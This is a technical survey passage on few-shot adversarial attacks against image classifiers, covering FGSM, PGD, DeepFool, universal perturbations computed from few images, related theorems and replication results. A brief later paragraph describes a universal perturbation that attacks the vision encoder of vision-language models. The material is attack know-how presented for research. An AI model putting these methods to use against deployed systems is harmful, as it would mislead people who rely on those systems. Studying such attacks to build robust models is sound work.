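# Few-shot adversarial attacks on machine-learning models

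## Adversarial examples and what makes an attack few-shot

A few-shot adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning model fail when the attacker has only a handful of examples to work from. The attacker may compute a noise pattern from a few images, train a stand-in for the real model on a few inputs, slip a few records into the model's training data, or write a few demonstrations into a language model's prompt. A full-data attack has the same aim but uses all or a large share of the model's training data.

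Both kinds grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed, within a stated limit, so that a model gets them wrong. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), notes that by 2004 researchers had found such inputs for the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues and Battista Biggio and colleagues independently found an effective way to compute them, and Szegedy's group showed that it worked on deep neural networks for image classification. Many later attacks assumed that the attacker had the model's weights, its training data, or permission to query it many times. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, point out that an outsider may have none of these and may be able to collect only some tens of examples from the same domain.

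### The definition and its limit on change

Take a classifier f, which gives a label to every input, and an input x whose correct label is y. An adversarial example is an input x + d that meets two conditions:

‖d‖ ≤ e and f(x + d) ≠ y

The change d is the perturbation, and the number e is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of d as a single number. The max norm is the largest change to any single feature, such as the brightness of one pixel. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under a max-norm budget of 0.05, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, the attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.05. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still states the definition with a max-norm limit. An untargeted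 attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce the label the attacker chose beforehand.

The budget is a proxy for the requirement that the correct answer stay the same. Without it, the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the classifier would meet the second condition by answering correctly. *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a 2018 overview of the field, recommends choosing e small enough that x + d keeps the class of x, so that the old label still applies and nobody has to label the new image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give a more physical reason: an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller differences. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant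 to Adversarial Attacks*, use the set of allowed perturbations to define the attacker's power formally. They choose the set to capture how similar two images look, and acknowledge that better notions of similarity have yet to be developed.

Perturbation budgets in published work often go far beyond sensor precision. Goodfellow and colleagues changed one network's answer on a photograph with a perturbation the size of the smallest bit in the image encoding, but Li and colleagues allow 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 25 of the 255 grey levels. Goodfellow and colleagues went up to 0.25 on black-and-white handwritten digits, arguing that each pixel there records little more than ink or no ink. Success rates measured at such different budgets are not directly comparable.

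Norms also describe many real attackers badly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake as adversarial, whether or not it is close to some original. One example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, because viewers will put up with it. Cropping can change nearly every pixel by far more than the usual budgets allow and still leave the content intact. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and had not used optimisation. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* calls the norm-bounded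 game a tool for basic research, valuable because it is clear and hard to win, and not a model of real-world security.

Text fits the definition even less well. NIST names two difficulties, which are that text is discrete and that the altered version has to keep its meaning. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so a small step along a gradient usually doesn't correspond to any real text. Counting changed words doesn't solve the problem, because inserting "not" reverses the sense of a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace every word and preserve it. An attack on text therefore needs a different limit, such as a cap on the number of edits together with some check on meaning. Malicious software raises a similar problem, since the altered program still has to run.

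### Three ways to compute the perturbation

Three methods recur in the literature on few-shot attacks, and all of them use a gradient with respect to the input. The attacker holds the model's weights fixed, computes how the error changes with each pixel, and adjusts the picture, whereas training computes how the error changes with each weight and adjusts the weights. The loss L(x, y), which training reduces, measures the error on an input x with correct label y and grows as the model gives less probability to y.

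The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x + e · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L is the gradient with respect to x, and the sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Every feature therefore moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. On handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25, this one step produced error rates of 99.9% in a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% in a stronger network.

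Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step at a smaller size. After each step, it moves the result to the nearest point within the budget and recomputes the gradient there. Mądry and colleagues describe this as a search for the d that maximizes the loss within the budget. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images and found that the losses it reached clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from two datasets of small images, but PGD has since become a standard attack.

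*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, whereas FGSM and PGD try to increase the loss within a fixed perturbation budget. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the smallest perturbation, which is the perpendicular step to the boundary between the two classes. For a deep network, the method approximates the network as linear around the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. It does not guarantee the true minimum. On CaffeNet, an image classifier, the average perturbation had 0.27% of the Euclidean length of the image, against 3.5% for FGSM. Some of that gap arises because the comparison used the Euclidean norm, which DeepFool was set to minimize, while FGSM is designed for the max norm.

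### What the attacker can see, and how to count success

A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute all these gradients directly. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. They must either estimate the gradients by changing the input slightly and observing how the output changes, or train a substitute model and hope for transfer, which is when an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. A no-box attacker cannot send the model any inputs.

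The usual terms for attacks don't clearly separate knowledge of the model from access to data. NIST's definition of a white-box attack includes knowledge of the training data, and it classifies an attacker who has the parameters but not the data as "gray-box". Many few-shot attacks are gray-box by this definition, since the attacker has all the model's weights, perhaps downloaded, and a few images, but papers on these attacks commonly call them white-box.

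A shortage of data is almost part of the definition of the no-box setting. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the attacker no access to the training data or the target model's outputs, only some samples that the model would probably classify correctly. The argument for keeping these samples few is that an attacker with as many as the training set contains could train a near copy of the target model, which would make the ban on training data meaningless.

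Attacks are commonly evaluated by their fooling rate or attack success rate. The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes under the attack. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) uses it to evaluate universal perturbations, which are fixed changes that make a model err on most inputs. Because this measure ignores the correct label, an input that the model already misclassified counts as fooled if the perturbation changes its predicted label. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated aim, so it depends on what that aim is and which attempts are counted.

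Suppose a model labels 70 of 100 images correctly, and an attack changes 50 of the labels, including 40 that were correct. The fooling rate is 50%. If the attacker's aim was to break correct answers, the attack success rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%. This difference matters in practice because GoogLeNet, a common target in this research, mislabelled 31.3% of ImageNet test images before any attack.

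### What "few" can count

"Few" most often refers to the number of examples the attacker holds. Li and colleagues work with 20 images or fewer from two classes. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) even builds universal perturbations without any images from the data distribution, using the network's internal features instead.

"Few" can also refer to queries, the calls that a black-box attacker makes to the victim model. Commercial systems may charge for each call or limit their number. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) defines three settings: one where queries are limited, one where the system returns only part of its output, and one where it returns only a label. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attack can use few images but many queries, or the reverse. A black-box attacker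 may need 1,000 queries to fool a model on one image, while the attacker whom Li and colleagues describe has up to 20 images and makes no queries.

In poisoning attacks, "few" refers to the number of training examples the attacker plants or alters before the victim model trains on them. The model may also train on millions of clean examples. With language models, "few" may refer to the number of demonstrations in a prompt, which are worked examples that show the model what kind of answer to give. Demonstrations don't change the model's weights and affect its output only while they are in the prompt.

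All of these differ from attacks on few-shot classifiers, which are models that learn a new task from a few labelled examples, often one or five per class. There, "few" refers to the examples the victim learns from, and the attacker might have an enormous dataset. The two are easy to confuse because some work on attacks borrows terms from few-shot classification, which calls the labelled examples that define the task the support set and the inputs to be classified the query set. Zhao, Ram and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Generate Image Source-Agnostic Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, use "support set" for the images from which the attacker computes a perturbation and "query set" for the unseen images on which they test it. Their victim is a classifier trained in the ordinary way.

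### When the number of examples matters

FGSM, PGD and DeepFool need only an input, its label and the model, so more data would not help an attacker who wants to fool a white-box model on one given photograph. The difference between few-shot and full-data attacks matters when the attack has to work on inputs the attacker has not seen, or when the attacker cannot access the model and needs examples to train a substitute.

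Zhao and colleagues took 1,000 tasks of four small images each and used PGD to compute one perturbation per task, meant to fool the classifier on all four images. The attack success rate was 100% on the images used to compute the perturbations, but it stayed below 30% on other images from the same classes, with the same classifier.

A linear classifier shows how small changes to many features can add up to change a prediction. Suppose it has 1,000 features and computes a score s(x) = w · x + b, answering "class A" if the score is positive and "class B" if it is negative. Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and the max-norm budget is 0.05, so the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.05. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts 0.05 from each feature with a positive weight and adds 0.05 to each feature with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so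 all 1,000 changes lower it by 5. An input with a score of 3 ends at −2 and changes from class A to class B.

In the general form given by Goodfellow and colleagues, the score moves by e · m · n, where e is the max norm of the change, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of features. Because e stays fixed as n grows, many tiny changes can add up to a large one. With ten features instead of 1,000, the same budget would move the score by 0.05. The direction of the change matters as much as the number of features. If the attacker chose the sign of each change at random across 1,000 features, most contributions would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.16.

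An attacker needs only one input of class A to find the FGSM perturbation for this classifier. With the logistic loss, the gradient at that input is the weight vector w multiplied by a number that varies with the input but is always negative. FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient, so the perturbation is −0.05 · sign(w) for every input of class A. Extra examples would not change this pattern, but the attacker could use them to estimate how often it will succeed. The perturbation lowers the score by 5, so an input with a score of 7 falls to 2 and keeps its label. The success rate is therefore the share of class A inputs whose scores lie below 5. DeepFool would find the same direction here but adjust the length to the input. For a score of 3, a change of 0.03 per feature reaches the boundary.

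The perturbation that pushes class A inputs over the boundary pushes class B inputs further from it, so class B inputs need the opposite sign. One fixed perturbation can therefore change only the labels of inputs the classifier assigns to class A, which caps its fooling rate at 50% when the classes are evenly divided. An attacker who can choose the sign for each input has no such cap. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised the error to 99%, although it can produce only two patterns for this kind of model, one the negative of the other.

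This example favors the attacker by assuming access to the gradient. Anyone who can compute the gradient of a linear classifier can usually read its weights too, and then needs no data. Without access to the model, one data point reveals almost nothing about 1,000 unknown weights, so the size of the dataset matters again.

The argument also fails at another point for deep networks, because their gradient changes from one input to another. A network built from the common piecewise-linear units behaves like a different linear classifier in each small region of the input space, so a pattern that works in one region may do little in the next. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that such networks are close enough to linear for the simple account to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that an input and its FGSM version lie in different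 linear regions, with more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM still fools these networks, but the gradient at one input is a less reliable guide to that input's neighbourhood than the linear account implies, and a poorer guide to other inputs.

These directions are related, though. In work on universal perturbations, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the shortest path to the decision boundary for many validation images and examined how many independent directions the paths contained. A linear classifier with two classes would have exactly one. CaffeNet had many, but a small number of them accounted for most of the variation. A random vector built from the leading 100 directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length not restricted to those directions. *Robustness of classifiers to universal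 perturbations* (2017) later traced the weakness to curvature as well. For most images, the boundary bends in a similar way along a shared set of directions, which a model with flat boundaries leaves out.

So a deep network has something like the single direction of the linear case, but spread over perhaps 100 dimensions. Finding 100 directions took at least 100 images. An attacker with four images can find at most four directions this way, and some of what the attacker learns from them will apply only to those images.

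## One perturbation computed from a few images

The directions that many images share help an attacker only if a handful of images is enough to find them. Several algorithms compute a universal perturbation from a set of images, and they differ mainly in how they combine the images. The oldest corrects a running total one image at a time and needs thousands of images to work well. Later algorithms solve one linear-algebra problem over all the images together, and they do nearly as well with a few dozen images as with a thousand. Every attack in this section is white-box, and nearly every test uses classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

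### Adding up minimal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues keep one candidate perturbation v and correct it whenever it fails on an image. The attacker chooses a perturbation budget and a target fooling rate, sets v to zero, and goes through the images one at a time:

1. Add v to the image and look at the predicted label. If it already differs from the label of the clean image, go on to the next image.
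2. If the label has not changed, compute the smallest extra change that carries the image, with v already added, over the nearest decision boundary.
3. Add this extra change to v. If the sum exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest vector that does not.

After each pass the attacker measures the fooling rate on the set, and starts another pass if the rate is still below the target.

Step 2 uses DeepFool, and Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) give the calculation in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*. For every label other than the current one, the attacker computes the gap g between that label's score and the current label's, and the gradient w of that gap with respect to the pixels. If the network were linear around this point, the boundary with the other label would be g/‖w‖ away. For example, a label with a gap of 2 and a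 gradient of length 4 is 0.5 away, while a label with a gap of 1 and a gradient of length 1 is 1 away, so the nearest boundary may not belong to the label with the second-highest score. The attacker picks the label with the nearest boundary and moves the image that distance towards it.

In step 3, if the budget is in the max norm, the attacker clips every pixel of v that exceeds the limit. If it is Euclidean, they shrink the whole vector.

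This shrinking can undo earlier corrections. Suppose inputs have only two features and the Euclidean budget is 4.5. Image P changes its label once it has moved 3 units along the first feature, and image Q once it has moved 4 units along the second. The correction for P gives v = (3, 0), and the correction for Q gives (3, 4), which has length 5. Shrunk to the budget, v becomes (2.7, 3.6) and fools the model on neither image. If Q instead changes its label after moving 4 units along (0.8, 0.6), a direction closer to P's, the vector (3, 0) already covers 2.4 of those units. Adding the missing 1.6 along that direction gives v = (4.28, 0.96), which has length 4.39, fits the budget and fools the model on both images. The method succeeds to the extent that the boundaries near different images face similar directions.

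Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations from 10,000 training images, ten per class, with a max-norm budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The perturbations fooled six networks on between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 validation images. The rates on the training images were at most 1.9 percentage points higher, so the perturbations hardly overfit with this much data. The checking in step 1 also matters, since on CaffeNet a plain sum of the adversarial perturbations of the same images fooled far fewer validation images than v did at a comparable length.

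The fooling rate falls sharply when the perturbation is computed from fewer images. With 500 images, one for every two classes, the method still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images, compared with 78.9% when it used the full 10,000. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, ran the published code on VGG-19 with 128 images and reached a fooling rate of roughly 20% after about ten minutes of computing. With 64 images the rate was 14%. A random vector fooled CaffeNet on 10% of images in a test with a Euclidean budget, so at 64 images the method may do little better than noise.

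Shuffling the order of the images produces a different perturbation each time, nearly at right angles to the others. A network therefore has many universal perturbations, and fine-tuning it on a handful of them does not remove the rest. The perturbations also make the network assign a few "dominant" labels to images from many classes, although the algorithm does not target any particular label.

### Singular vectors of a hidden layer

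Khrulkov and Oseledets leave the decision boundary aside and attack an intermediate stage of the network. Let h(x) be the output of one hidden layer for the image x. For a small perturbation v, the change in that output is approximately linear:

h(x + v) − h(x) ≈ J(x)v

J(x) is the Jacobian of the layer, a matrix with one row for each unit in the layer and one column for each pixel value. Each entry gives the rate at which that unit responds to that pixel. The attacker looks for the v that disturbs the layer most across all the images, and expects the disturbance to carry through the later layers and change the label. This needs neither the correct labels nor any search for a boundary. In full, the problem is to

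maximize the sum over images of ‖J(x)v‖ₚ', raised to the power q, subject to ‖v‖ₚ = e

where the first norm is the q-norm, which measures the disturbance, and the second is the p-norm, which measures the perturbation.

Since the first norm is raised to the power q, the quantity to maximize is the sum of |change|^q over every unit and every image. The solution is the (p, q)-singular vector of the matrix that stacks the Jacobians of all the images vertically. With p = q = 2, it is the ordinary top singular vector, the direction that the matrix stretches most. Khrulkov and Oseledets used the max norm for p, to match the usual perturbation budget, and set q to 10.

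The stacked matrix for 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19 would take roughly 30 terabytes to store. The power method avoids storing it, because it needs only the products of the matrix with a vector, and automatic differentiation supplies those in a fraction of a second. With the max norm, the method runs as follows:

1. Start from some pattern v.
2. Compute the change that v causes in every unit for every image.
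3. Raise the size of each change to the power q − 1 and keep its sign.
4. Multiply by the transposed matrix, which turns the changes in the units back into one number per pixel value.
5. Keep only the sign of each number, take the resulting pattern of +1s and −1s as the new v, and return to step 2.

Once v settles, the attacker multiplies it by the budget.

A case with two pixels and two images, each with a single hidden unit, shows one round. Let the rows of the stacked matrix be (3, −2) and (1, −1), and let q be 2. The starting pattern (1, 1) changes the units by 1 and 0, so the sum of squares is 1. Multiplying back gives 1 · (3, −2) + 0 · (1, −1) = (3, −2), whose signs are (1, −1). This new pattern changes the units by 5 and 2, which raises the sum of squares to 29. Another round returns the same signs, so the method stops. With many pixels, the method can settle on a good pattern that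 isn't the best, because finding the best is hard for most choices of p and q. FGSM is the special case with one image and the loss in place of the hidden layer, so the matrix has a single row, the gradient, and the answer is its sign.

Khrulkov and Oseledets computed their perturbations from 64 images, with the same max-norm budget of 10, and tested them on 50,000. The best layer gave a fooling rate of 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. With only 16 images, the rate on VGG-19 was still 56%. Larger sets added little, and with q = 5 the rate levelled off at roughly 63%. They estimated that a run with 32 images and 30 rounds would take about a minute. By their account, the iterative method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needs 3,000 images to reach a rate of about 60%.

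Perturbations computed from layers near the input worked best. Khrulkov and Oseledets noticed that the patterns resemble the images that most activate edge-detecting units, and suggested that the attack disrupts this early stage of image processing. If early layers detect the same simple features in every image, their Jacobians are probably similar across images, which would help explain why a few images are enough.

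The figure of 64 images does not include the data used to compare layers. Khrulkov and Oseledets measured fooling rates for several layers on the 50,000 test images and highlighted the best. On VGG-19, the four layers they list ranged from 33% to 60%, and the singular value did not predict which would be best. The layer with a value of 785 gave 60%, while one with a value of 3,064 gave 52%. An attacker with only 64 images would have to choose the layer by trying each on those images, or guess.

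### The shared direction of per-image attacks

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, need no hidden layer and no choice of p and q. Their algorithm, SVD-Universal, takes the output of any ordinary attack and looks for the direction that the perturbations have in common:

1. Run the attack on each image in a small sample, to get one perturbation per image.
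2. Scale each perturbation to length 1.
3. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
4. Take the top right singular vector of the matrix, and scale it to the budget.

The vector in step 4 is the unit vector whose squared inner products with the rows have the largest sum. Because the inner products are squared, a row and its opposite count the same. Suppose two images have attack directions (1, 0) and (−0.8, −0.6), which are almost opposite. Their average is (0.1, −0.3), which is not close to parallel to either direction. The top singular vector is about (0.95, 0.32), halfway between (1, 0) and the reverse of the second direction, and its squared inner product with each row is 0.9.

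Kamath and colleagues applied this to the plain gradient, FGSM and DeepFool, using 64 images from the ImageNet validation set. Samples of 128 and 1,024 images did no better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, 100 images did about as well as 10,000.

SVD-Universal's perturbations are weak, however. At a Euclidean length of 18, which is 4% of the average length of an image, they fooled VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 on 9% to 13% of images. At 14% of the average length, the rates were 24% to 38%. The iterative method's perturbations, computed from the same 64 images and rescaled to the same length, reached 28% to 36%, so SVD-Universal, though simpler, is no stronger.

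Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the singular vectors of Khrulkov and Oseledets fool more images, but they compare the two methods at the 4% length, which puts their own method, SVD-Universal, at a disadvantage. A pattern that changes each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224-by-224 image by exactly 10 has a Euclidean length of about 3,880, or nearly 8% of the average image length of 50,000. At 7.1%, the closest length they tested, SVD-Universal fooled 14% to 21% of images. The hidden-layer attack of Khrulkov and Oseledets fooled 44% to 60%, so most of the gap remains.

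### Two theorems about the sample

Kamath and colleagues explain the result with two theorems. The first is about how much an attacker loses by using one perturbation for all inputs instead of a separate one for each. Let a(x) be the ordinary attack's perturbation for the input x, and let u(x) be a(x) scaled to length 1. Let M be the average of u(x)u(x)ᵀ over all inputs. The top eigenvalue λ of M is the average squared cosine of the angle between u(x) and v, where v is the single direction that makes this average largest. λ equals 1 when all the attack directions lie on one line, and it is 0.9 in the example with two images.

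The theorem assumes that the decision boundary near each input is roughly flat. Any change z that goes as far in the direction of a(x) as a(x) itself does must also change the label, which in symbols means that z · a(x) ≥ ‖a(x)‖² is enough. Let R be the length of the longest a(x), and choose any number δ between 0 and √λ. The theorem then states that a vector u of length R/δ along v satisfies

fooling rate of u ≥ fooling rate of the original attack − (1 − λ)/(1 − δ²)

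With λ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, the fooling rate drops by at most 0.1/0.75, or about 13 points, and u is twice as long as the longest per-input perturbation. If the per-input attack fools 95% of inputs, the universal perturbation fools at least 82%. Reducing δ to 0.25 lowers the maximum drop only to 11 points and doubles the length of u again. With λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the maximum drop is 0.5/0.75, or about 67 points, so the universal perturbation is guaranteed to fool only 28% of inputs. No choice of δ can bring the maximum drop below 1 − λ.

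The guarantee therefore depends heavily on how close λ is to 1. Kamath and colleagues show that the singular values of the attack directions on CIFAR-10 fall quickly, but λ could still be well below 1. If the directions spread evenly over 100 dimensions, λ would be 0.01 and the guarantee would be vacuous. The length R/δ is also large, because a single input far from the boundary sets R for all the others.

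The second theorem concerns the number of images. The attacker can't compute M, which averages over all inputs, and instead computes the same average over k images. The theorem says that the estimated direction comes close to v when k is of the order of

r · log n / t²

where n is the number of input features, t is the relative error allowed in the estimate of M, and r is the intrinsic dimension of M. The intrinsic dimension is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. Because every attack direction has length 1, the eigenvalues of M add up to 1, and r is simply 1/λ.

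The proof first uses a standard bound on estimated covariance matrices to show that k images bring the estimate within tλ of M. Weyl's inequality then limits the error in the top eigenvalue to the same amount. Finally, the Davis-Kahan theorem limits the error in the direction to about t/γ, where γλ is the gap between the two largest eigenvalues. The gap has to be wider than the error in the estimate, because if the two eigenvalues were nearly equal, the direction computed from a small sample could be wrong or a mixture of both.

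Input size has little effect on the number of images needed, which grows with the logarithm of the number of colour values. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072, but the logarithm rises only from 8.0 to 11.9, so ImageNet needs about 50% more images. The spread of the attack directions matters much more. The intrinsic dimension is 1.1 at λ = 0.9, 2 at λ = 0.5 and 100 at λ = 0.01, so the last case needs 90 times as many images as the first.

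The formula leaves out a constant, so it does not give an exact sample size. Even if the constant were 1, the formula would require about 380 images for λ = 0.5 and t = 0.25, six times the 64 that sufficed in practice. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is weaker than their experimental results. The theorem does explain why images with more pixels need not require a larger sample.

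### The sign problem in the first theorem

The proof of the first theorem has a gap where it turns a direction into a fixed vector. The proof defines an input as aligned if the cosine between a(x) and v is at least δ in absolute value. In the average that gives λ, each aligned input contributes at most 1 and every other input at most δ², so at most a share (1 − λ)/(1 − δ²) of inputs are not aligned. This part of the argument is sound. For every aligned input, the inner product of u with a(x) is at least ‖a(x)‖² in absolute value, and the proof then concludes that x ± u has crossed the boundary.

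The assumption about the boundary covers only positive inner products, though. If u · a(x) is large and negative, adding u moves the input away from the boundary that a(x) was made to cross. The attacker would have to subtract u for that input, but the attack adds the same vector to every input.

The linear classifier from the previous section shows that the stated bound can fail. All its attack directions lie on one line, with opposite signs for the two classes, so λ = 1 and the theorem implies that u fools at least as many inputs as DeepFool. DeepFool fools every input, but a fixed vector can fool only one of the two classes.

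*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), an early version of the curvature study mentioned in the previous section, had already drawn the distinction this step needs. It defines v as a universal direction if, for most inputs x, either x + v or x − v changes the label, and as a universal vector if x + v alone does so for most inputs. A linear classifier with two balanced classes has a universal direction but no universal vector. For flat boundaries, the paper proves only that a small universal direction exists.

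The first theorem of Kamath and colleagues holds if it is read as a statement about directions. For a fixed vector u, the aligned inputs that the ordinary attack fools split into two groups, one for each sign, and the larger group contains at least half of them. The better of u and −u is therefore sure to reach half of the stated bound. With λ = 0.9, δ = 0.5 and an attack that always succeeds, the guaranteed rate is 43% instead of 87%.

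Recovering the full bound requires a further condition. It would be enough for u · a(x) to be positive for nearly all aligned inputs, or for the label to change whenever u · a(x) is large in absolute value. Curvature makes the second condition more plausible, because where the boundary bends towards an input, a sideways step in either direction can reach it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) prove that small universal vectors exist if the boundary bends this way along a set of directions that most inputs share.

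They also tested this on LeNet, a small network, with CIFAR-10. From 100 images, they estimated the directions in which the boundary curves most, then drew random vectors from the space those directions span. These vectors fooled nearly 85% of validation images. The iterative method needed at least 2,000 images to fool about as many. Random vectors drawn from the directions of the shortest paths to the boundary, which don't account for curvature, fooled fewer.

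A single vector fooled CaffeNet on 93.3% of images, so fooling rates on deep networks can exceed the limit of one half. This may be because most images lie near the regions of the same few dominant labels, so their attack directions point towards those labels and the signs largely agree. The ImageNet results of Kamath and colleagues don't settle whether this holds for SVD-Universal, because their rates reach only 38%, below the level at which the sign problem would have to appear.

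In practice, an attacker can choose the sign by trying both u and −u on the available images. If the two vectors would change the labels of 35% and 15% of all images, a sample of 64 would show about 22 changed labels for one and 10 for the other. The sign is also ambiguous in the second theorem, because if v is a singular vector, so is −v. The version of the Davis-Kahan theorem that Kamath and colleagues quote in their appendix shows only that the estimated direction is close to v or −v.

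### Repeat tests and newer networks

In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reran the iterative method with 10,000 and with 500 images, under the same max-norm budget of 10, and compared it with newer methods, including their own. The table gives the fooling rates on the ImageNet validation set.

| Network | Iterative method, 10,000 images | Iterative method, 500 images | Zhang and colleagues, 500 images |
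|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 84.3% | 48.7% | 96.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 55.0% | 15.9% | 88.1% |
| VGG-16 | 75.4% | 26.7% | 96.8% |
| VGG-19 | 74.8% | 26.1% | 96.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 57.4% | 18.0% | 83.9% |

With 10,000 images, the repeated VGG results come within about three percentage points of the originals, but the GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 results are more than 20 points lower. With 500 images, GoogLeNet's rate is about half of the original 30%. The two teams may have used different stopping rules or different trained copies of the networks. Either way, the 30% figure is not a dependable estimate of the rate this method reaches with 500 images.

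The last column shows that the method limited the results more than the number of images did. Zhang and colleagues use gradient steps to maximize the average loss over the images. Before each step, they slightly adjust the network's weights and the images to make the network more confident in its original answers, then update the perturbation against this harder version. With 10,000 images the same procedure reached 92.9% to 98.4%, so the extra 9,500 images added less than two points on AlexNet and the two VGG networks. On VGG-19, the results of all the methods they compared levelled off once the set passed a certain size.

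Other results for plain gradient methods conflict. When Zhang and colleagues cut the set from 10,000 images to 500, the simplest method they tested fell from 90% to 19% on ResNet-152. Weng and colleagues found that going down to 100 images made little difference on ResNet-50, whether they optimized the perturbation directly or trained a network to generate it. The number of updates may explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues always made 20 passes in batches of 125, so cutting the images also cut the updates from 1,600 to 80.

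Weng and colleagues also replaced the ImageNet images with photographs from COCO, a separate collection. With 20,000 images and the same loss, the average fooling rate across three networks was 94.2% for ImageNet and 93.3% for COCO. An attacker may therefore not need any images from the victim's training data.

The classifiers in the original experiments and the 2025 repeat are all designs from before 2020. In *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024) tested the hidden-layer attack on newer ones, using 256 images and the same budget on nine networks. Two were vision transformers, which split a picture into patches and relate them to one another. The fooling rate was 50% on ResNet-101, 31% and 26% on the transformers DeiT and ViT, and 13% on EfficientNet-B3, a convolutional network from 2019. The attack still works on the transformers,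 but at about half the rate Khrulkov and Oseledets reported for VGG-19 with a quarter of the images. Oseledets worked on both studies, so the 2024 study is not an independent replication. It also does not cover the iterative method or SVD-Universal.

Kuvshinova and colleagues chose the layer and q for each network by testing on 5,000 further images, so the attack really needs far more than 256 images, although none of them needed labels. The search confirmed that layers near the input are the most vulnerable. Contrary to the earlier finding that a larger q works better, a small q gave higher rates for most networks. The third step of the method raises the size of each unit's change to the power q − 1. With q = 1 all units count equally, while with q = 10 a unit that changes twice as much as another counts 512 times as much.

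They also developed a sparse version that changes only 5% of the pixels but can change those by much more than 10. Computed from the same 256 images, it fooled ResNet-101 on 95% of images, ViT on 53% and EfficientNet-B3 on 15%. The two versions' budgets are too different for a direct comparison. Median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, weakened the sparse attack on EfficientNet-B3.

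Universal perturbations also affect systems that combine vision with language. In *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) computed one perturbation for all images by attacking only the vision encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. They found the weakness concentrated in one component of the encoder's middle attention layers. The perturbation also worked on other systems that used the same encoder with a different language model. Because their algorithm differs from the three above, the result shows that newer systems are also vulnerable, but not whether the earlier sample sizes are enough to attack them.

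## Generalising from a few examples to unseen inputs

The linear-algebra methods need a few dozen images to find a direction that also works on new ones. In Zhao and colleagues' four-image tasks, drawn from CIFAR-10, PGD perturbations fooled the classifier on all the seen images but on fewer than 30% of new ones. To improve on this, they first trained their attack on many such tasks. Other researchers train a network to produce perturbations, or create them without using any images. Since 2025, several teams have tried universal attacks on vision-language models.

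### Why a perfect fit fails on new images

For each task, the attacker looks for the perturbation v that minimizes

f(v; S) = sum of loss(x + v, y) over the images in S + λ‖v‖₁

S is the support set, the four images the attacker holds. The last term is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, and λ sets its weight. The loss for each image falls to zero once the classifier mislabels it. When all four are mislabeled, only the size term remains, so further steps can only shrink v. Because this formula penalizes size instead of capping it, the success rates below are not comparable with those measured at a fixed perturbation budget.

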